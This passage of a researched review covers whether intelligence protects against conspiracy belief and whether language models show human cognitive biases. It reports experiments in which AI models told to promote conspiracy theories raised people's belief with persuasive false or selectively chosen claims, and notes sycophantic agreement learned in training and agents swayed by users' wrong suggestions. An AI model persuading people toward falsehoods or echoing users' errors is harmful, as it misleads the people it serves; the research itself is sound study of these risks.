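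It is also unclear whether prompting people to think carefully reduces conspiracy belief. In 2014, Viren Swami and colleagues reported that getting people to think more analytically made them less likely to believe conspiracy theories. Većkalov, Gligorić and Petrović later repeated two of these experiments with much larger samples and found no such effect. A few minutes of prompting is much weaker than a lifelong habit of analytic thinking, so this failure to replicate doesn't prove that the habit has no effect. But it removes what had been the most direct evidence that analytic thinking itself causes disbelief.

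### Looking for a reversal

*Reasoning ability predicts irrational worldview but not conspiracy belief* found that fluid intelligence predicted pseudoscientific and paranormal beliefs but explained less than 2% of the variance in conspiracy belief. The title's apparent conflict with the meta-analyses is mostly a matter of wording, since a correlation of −0.13 also explains less than 2% of the variance. People who held conspiracy beliefs also tended to hold other irrational beliefs, and all of these beliefs were associated with closed-mindedness, but reasoning ability was more strongly related to the others than to conspiracy belief.

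This may be because conspiracy theories vary more in plausibility. No evidence supports astrology, whereas a list of conspiracy theories usually includes some that are at least possible. If ability helps people reject only the implausible ones, a total score that covers both kinds will show a weaker link.

A stronger challenge would be a group in which more intelligent people were more prone to conspiracy beliefs. A few studies find positive correlations, but chance alone would produce some. If the true correlation were −0.19 everywhere, about 3% of studies with 100 people and 9% of studies with 50 people would still come out positive. The 6% that Yelbuz, Madan and Alper found not to be negative is therefore unsurprising.

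If the negative correlation between intelligence and conspiracy beliefs reverses anywhere, it is most likely to be among highly intelligent people, since they should be the best at rationalising. Nearly all the studies that Bowes and colleagues combined recruited from the general community or from universities, so they provide little evidence about the very top of the range. If the average correlation of −0.16 held all the way up, about 35% of people with an IQ above 130 would still be more prone to conspiracy beliefs than the average person, so meeting several highly intelligent believers would not be evidence of a reversal.

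A survey of a high-IQ society would have a selection problem, because members must want to join as well as score highly. People who like to feel special are a little more prone to conspiracy belief. Bowes and colleagues report correlations of 0.16 for the need to be unique and 0.22 for narcissism. If such people are also keener to join, a society could contain a higher proportion of believers than the general population even if intelligence reduced belief. A representative sample with many very intelligent people would be much better evidence.

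### Education and social position

More intelligent people tend to stay in education longer and get better jobs, and either of these might explain why they believe fewer conspiracy theories. Someone with a secure job and some influence at work has less reason to think that powerful people are plotting against her. Bowes and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between feeling powerless and conspiracy belief, and CREST reports a correlation of 0.54 for perceived discrimination.

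A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If *a* is ability, *b* is belief and *p* is feeling powerless, the correlation between ability and belief among people who feel equally powerless is

$$r_{ab\cdot p}=\frac{r_{ab}-r_{ap}\,r_{bp}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ap}^2)(1-r_{bp}^2)}}$$

With correlations of −0.16 between ability and belief and 0.28 between powerlessness and belief, the effect of controlling for powerlessness depends on how strongly it correlates with ability. If that correlation is −0.3, the correlation between ability and belief shrinks to about −0.08, half the original figure. If it is −0.1, the result is about −0.14. Social position could therefore account for much of the correlation between ability and belief or very little of it, and the meta-analyses don't report the figure needed to tell which.

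Statistical control can also remove part of the effect being studied. If ability helps people do well at school, and school teaches them how to judge a source, then education is one way ability protects them from conspiracy beliefs, and comparing only people with equal education would hide that benefit. Ståhl and van Prooijen cite earlier research in which analytic thinking explained part of the link between education and disbelief in conspiracy theories, so the effects of education and analytic thinking are hard to separate.

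Some people who believe institutions discriminate against them are right, and their general suspicion may accurately reflect their experience. Relative deprivation, the sense of having less than one deserves compared with others, correlated with conspiracy belief at only 0.12 in CREST's analysis, which suggests that feeling wronged by someone matters more than feeling worse off. But a person who already believes in a hostile plot may be quicker to see discrimination, so the large correlation between perceived discrimination and conspiracy belief doesn't show which came first.

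### Changing believers' minds

If people mainly use their reasoning to defend conspiracy beliefs, good arguments should do little to weaken those beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this with 2,190 believers. Each discussed a theory of their choice with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, which replied with evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

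About a quarter of the participants went from believing their theory to doubting it, according to Nautilus. Costello told the magazine that the conversations had an effect on average even among people who knew their theory very well. These people have the most counterarguments ready, so the effect on them is some evidence against the rationalisation hypothesis, although knowing a lot about a theory isn't the same as being intelligent.

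The effect seems to come more from the evidence than from how it is delivered. *Just the facts* (2025) varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, cite such experiments as showing that the effect depends mainly on relevant facts.

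They then tried the method when few facts were available, in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who talked to the model about something else. A plain list of the known facts worked less well. After the attack on Trump, the model relied more on asking questions and urging caution while so little was known. The drop in belief suggests that many people had not considered how thin the evidence was.

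People who respond to arguments can be persuaded by bad ones as well as good ones. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told AI models to argue either for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
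|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points even when the researchers had told it to promote the theory. False arguments from the other models were about as persuasive as true ones, because people had no easy way to check claims during a conversation. True claims could also mislead if a model chose them selectively.

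When another conversation corrected the false claims made by GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. In the same experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

These results count against the idea that conspiracy believers are immune to reason, but they also suggest limits to how much reasoning can help them. A person who weighs arguments well will still reach false conclusions from invented facts. Intelligence might help someone notice that a claim sounds wrong or look it up afterwards, but that is a different skill from following the argument.

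The experiments' results on education are their closest test of the role of ability. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured how far apart people ended up after the two kinds of conversation. The gap ranged from about 18 points in the quarter of participants who were hardest to move to 39 points in the quarter who were easiest. It was clearly larger among people who trusted AI more, but only 1.6 points smaller among more educated people.

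That figure could be due to chance. The researchers compared about ten characteristics, and even if none of them mattered, there would be a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual test of significance. The measure also adds together movement toward and away from the theory. A smaller total might mean that educated people were harder to fool or that they were harder to correct, and only the second would support the view that clever people defend their beliefs better. To tell these apart, researchers would need to give believers an intelligence test before the conversation and report movement in each direction separately.

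## Human-style reasoning errors in AI systems of growing capability

Language models learned to write from human text and may have picked up human reasoning errors from it. The same text also contains plenty of advice on avoiding those errors, so a more capable model might copy the errors more faithfully or get better at avoiding them. Larger models now tend to make fewer of the classic errors than smaller ones do. But the improvement is uneven, longer reasoning doesn't reliably help, and many of the remaining errors differ from people's.

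### Measuring a bias in a language model

Researchers typically write two versions of a prompt that differ only in something that shouldn't affect the answer. A model's answers vary between attempts, so researchers run each version several times and compare the averages.

Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring experiment of 1974 is a simple example. They spun a wheel that always stopped at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Then they asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the 10 and 45% among those who saw the 65. Dividing the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors gives an anchoring index:

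$$\frac{45-25}{65-10}\approx 0.36$$

An index of 0 means the wheel made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the wheel did. Someone who knew the true figure, about 28%, would score 0. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, gave six small language models this question and variants about other groups of countries. Higher anchors mostly raised the models' estimates, though by very different amounts.

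Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, instead compares a prompt that contains an anchor with one that doesn't. The model chooses from *n* numbered options, and its score is

$$s=k\,\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1}$$

where μ with subscript *C* is the average option number without the anchor, μ with subscript *T* is the average with it, and *k* is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. Suppose the options run from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and a model's estimates average 30% without the wheel and 45% after it stops at 65. These averages correspond to option numbers 4 and 5.5, so the score is 1.5/10, or 0.15. If the wheel had instead lowered the average to 15%, the score would be −0.15. The size of the error would be the same, but people don't make that error.

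A shift toward the anchor isn't always a mistake, because some numbers are informative. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) therefore presents the same number both as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as a figure from a reliable source. A good reasoner would ignore the number in the first case and use it in the second.

### Where the errors could come from

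A language model first learns to predict text. If most people who write about a subject repeat a myth, the myth is often the best prediction, and a better predictor will repeat it more reliably. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans found signs of this with *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that invite popular false answers. One question is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

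Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski saw a similar pattern in 2023, when they gave OpenAI's models puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Up to GPT-3, larger models were more likely to give the intuitive wrong answer that people give. The smallest models didn't understand the questions well enough to make this mistake. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers stopped them from writing out their reasoning.

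Both results are now out of date. After teaching a model to continue text as a person might, developers now train it further to give accurate and useful answers. According to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it sounds, because the famous puzzles and their solutions appear in the text that models learn from.

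The further training can introduce errors of its own. Part of it rewards answers that people rate highly, and if people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes one family of biases to this stage of training but doesn't test that explanation. For example, three models from 2024 chose the first option listed in 77–79% of opinion questions, compared with 37% expected by chance. A prompt telling the models to ignore the order helped a great deal, but similar warnings about errors such as anchoring made the answers slightly worse.

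*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested whether models' biases come from initial or further training by swapping the further-training data between models. Models with the same initial training generally had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same further training. Initial training therefore seems to matter more overall, though particular biases could still come from further training.

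Greater capability should remove errors that come from ignorance, as well as slips that a model would catch by checking. There is less reason to expect it to remove errors that training rewards, because a more capable model is better at producing whatever earns reward. Myths are an intermediate case, because a capable model has usually learned both the myth and the correction, and its further training affects which one it gives.

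### Larger models

The broadest comparison, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), tested 45 models on eight biases. Psychologists helped write 220 everyday scenarios, a program turned these into thousands of prompts, and the models gave 2.8 million answers. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

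The effect of size is clearest in the Qwen2.5 models because they differ in little besides their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

| Parameters | Biased answers, all eight biases | Confirmation | Framing | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57% | 60% | 70% | 57% |
| 7 billion | 39% | 5% | 64% | 53% |
| 32 billion | 31% | 8% | 40% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 31% | 9% | 44% | 60% |

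Confirmation bias had almost disappeared in models with 7 billion parameters. Representativeness bias (judging by resemblance to a stereotype) was slightly lower at that size, but a little higher in the two largest models than in the smallest. The average bias stopped falling at 32 billion parameters. Across all 45 models, size explained 20% of the variance in one bias but less than 10% in six of the other seven.

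Knipper and colleagues describe the benefit of size inconsistently. They write in one place that models above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", and in another that they reduce it by up to 39.5%. Larger models did better on the whole, and most of the improvement in the Qwen2.5 family came below 32 billion parameters.

Some answers they count as biased look reasonable. In one of their examples, you meet an electrician and a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, the other dress trousers and a shirt, and you have to say which is the therapist. The approved answer is that it could be either. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the person in dress trousers is more likely to be the therapist. Counting such answers as biased may partly explain why the largest Qwen2.5 models did no better than the smallest on representativeness.

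### Longer reasoning

If biases come from hasty first answers, a model that reasons before answering should be less biased. Knipper and colleagues found some support for this. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained to reason at length, gave biased answers 20% of the time, compared with 31% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. But a version of Llama 70B trained to reason was biased as often as the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, 26% of the time. Across all the models, reasoning made a substantial difference only to the framing effect.

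Kraishan tested the idea more directly in October 2026, using seven models from four developers and 12,350 calls. Each of the 30 business scenarios had one version designed to trigger a bias and one without the trigger. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning sibling or with the same model with reasoning switched off. The reasoning models were no less biased. Ignoring the direction of the bias, their scores averaged 0.03 higher, with a margin of error from 0.01 lower to 0.07 higher, so reasoning is likely to have reduced bias only slightly, if at all.

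The scores also didn't reliably shrink as the models reasoned for longer, but the range of lengths was too narrow to show what much longer reasoning would do. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero. The other two reasoning models mostly ignored the limits and used between 1,000 and 1,700 on average.

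The direction of the scores was more surprising:

| Bias | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Human direction in all seven models |
| Availability | −0.04 | No clear effect |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | Opposite direction in all seven |
| Confirmation | −0.14 | Opposite direction in all seven |
| Framing | −0.34 | Opposite direction in all seven |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | Opposite direction in all seven |

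Only the results for anchoring and framing are statistically reliable. Each bias was tested with just five scenarios, so one or two unusual scenarios can change the average. Most of the models were also mid-tier ones from 2025 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

Another problem is that the loss aversion score may count good answers as biased ones. Kraishan suggests that the models may simply have chosen the option with the higher expected value, as someone indifferent to risk would. If that explains the shift, the models made no error, because they were responding to a relevant difference between the two versions. Loss aversion contributes about a third of the average score across the six biases, so this problem may also affect the comparison of reasoning models with their siblings.

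Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect.

### Agents that gather their own evidence

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, November 2026) covers the newest models with published results. Xiao and Yu gave AI agents questions about fictional people and events, and a small collection of documents to search. Some documents supported the right answer and others a wrong one. One experiment changed only which kind came first in the search results. In another, the user added a wrong suggestion: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

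| Model | Rise in wrong answers when a misleading document comes first | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 points | 15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 points | none detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 points | none detected |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33 points | 44 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 points | 42 points |

The order of the results misled Opus 5 more than Haiku 4.5, and Sol more than Luna, even though Opus 5 and Sol are the more capable models. This is partly because the weaker models often didn't choose an answer. Haiku 4.5 declined in 64% of runs and Opus 5 in 3%, so Opus 5 had many more chances to be wrong.

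The order effect may also be less irrational than it looks. In the example that Xiao and Yu describe, three documents supported the right answer and two the wrong one, but the first page of results showed one of each. The agent could search or open a document only three times in total. If it searched once and opened both documents, it would see no majority and could use the order to break the tie. When the researchers put all five documents in the prompt, the order made no detectable difference to nine of the ten models. Opus 5's mistakes came from stopping too soon. It never gave the wrong answer after opening the document that supported the right answer, but it left that document unopened in 71% of the runs where the misleading one came first.

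The wrong suggestion affected the two GPT-5.6 models in a way that resembles confirmation bias. Their searches returned more documents that agreed with the suggestion, so they came across evidence against it much less often. Sol never followed the suggestion once it had opened a document that contradicted it. Its searches may have returned more agreeing documents simply because the queries included the suggested name, which a keyword search would match to documents about that person. An instruction to look for contrary evidence improved the accuracy of both GPT-5.6 models, but MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate even though it opened contrary evidence more often.

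More capable models did not always do better in other recent tests either. *DERELAB* (2026) measured how often models kept their first prediction after new information changed the correct answer. On problems about rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 did so 43% of the time and the smaller GPT-5 mini only 2%. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had models rate pieces of work. Including an earlier score in the prompt lowered the ratings of seven of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell the most, by about 0.7 points.

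### Moral choices and social judgements

Some errors are stronger in models than in people. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared language models with 285 Americans on 22 moral dilemmas. When the choice was between causing a harm and allowing a greater one, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than the people did.

Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model with this tendency might say no when asked whether to report a colleague, and no again when asked whether to keep quiet. By comparing models with and without further training, Cheung and colleagues traced both tendencies to the stage that turns a model into a chatbot. This fits the suspicion that training can add errors that greater ability won't remove.

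*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) cites this paper in support of the much broader claim that models exaggerate human biases and that many of these biases are getting worse with each generation. It is a commentary without new experiments, and most of its evidence concerns social prejudice. In one study it cites, models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs than speakers of standard English who said the same thing. Marin-Llobet and colleagues think that further training teaches models to state the unbiased answer but leaves the underlying association in place.

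This is a plausible account of prejudice, which people often hide and which developers train models not to express. It applies poorly to errors such as anchoring and framing, where Knipper and colleagues found that larger models usually did better.

### Conspiracy questionnaires

*Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025) tested four mid-sized open models on 126 statements from questionnaires on conspiracy belief. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models mildly agreed that the truth is hidden from the public (3.8 on average) and that there are no coincidences (3.4), but disagreed with claims about UFOs (2.2). A version of Google's Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed agreed more than the others, and Qwen3 agreed least.

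Corso and colleagues compared some of the answers with earlier results from people:

| Statement | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The public never hears about many very important events | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Secret organisations greatly influence political decisions | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Events that seem unconnected are often the result of secret activities | 2.9 | 3.8 |

The models' figures appear to be averages over groups of similar statements, so the comparison is rough. Agreement with the first statement is hardly an error, since governments do keep secrets. Agreement with the third is the best sign of a conspiratorial slant, and the models agreed with it more than people did. However, the four models were similar in size, so the results can't show whether this slant changes with capability.

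The researchers then described a person's age, sex, race, wealth and politics, and asked the models to predict that person's answers. These personas moved the scores toward the neutral 3, which meant more agreement with claims that the models had rejected. The models predicted more conspiracy belief for Republicans, poorer people and older people. Research on people has found more belief among the young, or no effect of age, so the models' predictions about older people seem to be mistaken. But a prediction about someone else is weak evidence of how a model would answer for itself.

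Instructions had a much larger effect. When the prompt listed a few conspiracy statements as the model's beliefs, average agreement with the other conspiracy statements rose above 4.5. The models were role-playing a believer, but part of the portrayal was inaccurate. Their agreement with statements about being open-minded also rose slightly, whereas people who believe conspiracy theories tend to be less open-minded.

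A model can also pass on conspiracy theories without agreeing with them. In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) asked six models to make false texts sound like journalism. The models reproduced conspiratorial passages more readily than false claims from a fact-checking collection, although models could identify typical features of conspiratorial writing when asked.

### Whether these are the same errors

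A model might give the same wrong answer as a person for a different reason, such as recognising a famous experiment and producing the expected result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested for this by running classic experiments with and without naming them in the prompt. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The anchoring figure is the index described earlier, and the other figures are proportions or differences between proportions.

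| Effect | Experiment not named | Experiment named | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a group that is plainly wrong | 0 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Anchoring, known facts | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Anchoring, invented quantities | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |

When the prompt named the conformity experiment, the model sometimes stated the correct answer and then gave the group's wrong one anyway. It seems to have been playing a participant. But two Llama models didn't conform even when the prompt named the experiment.

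Anchoring is the most human-looking bias in Kraishan's results, but Bose's results make it look less human. In Bose's tests, the model ignored the anchor when it knew the answer and almost copied it when the quantity was invented. With an invented quantity, the anchor is the only information the model has, so using it may be sensible. People usually move some way toward an anchor, partly because they often half-know the answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models resisted anchors when confident, even if wrong, and were swayed by them when unsure, even if right. Questions that a model can partly answer would therefore be a better test of whether it anchors as people do.

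Xiao and Yu's experiment on sunk costs also points to a different cause. They gave agents a record of ten steps of work that had led nowhere. In eight of the nine models tested, agents given this record were less likely to change strategy than agents given an equally long record of neutral work. In people, part of the sunk cost effect comes from feeling responsible for the failed course of action, but the agents behaved much the same whether the prompt described the work as their own or as someone else's. They seem to have continued a pattern in the text, and they showed no sign of wanting to justify past effort.

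Most of these errors therefore resemble human biases but have different causes. The searches that favoured a user's suggestion come closest, since a person who typed the suggested name into a search engine would be misled in the same way. Because the causes differ, a remedy that works on people by making them slow down may do little for a model. The difference also affects what to test for. Kraishan points out that an auditor who checks only whether framing sways a model in the same direction as people would miss a model that is swayed just as far in the opposite direction. The same auditor would have no reason to check whether a model says "no" to both versions of a moral question.
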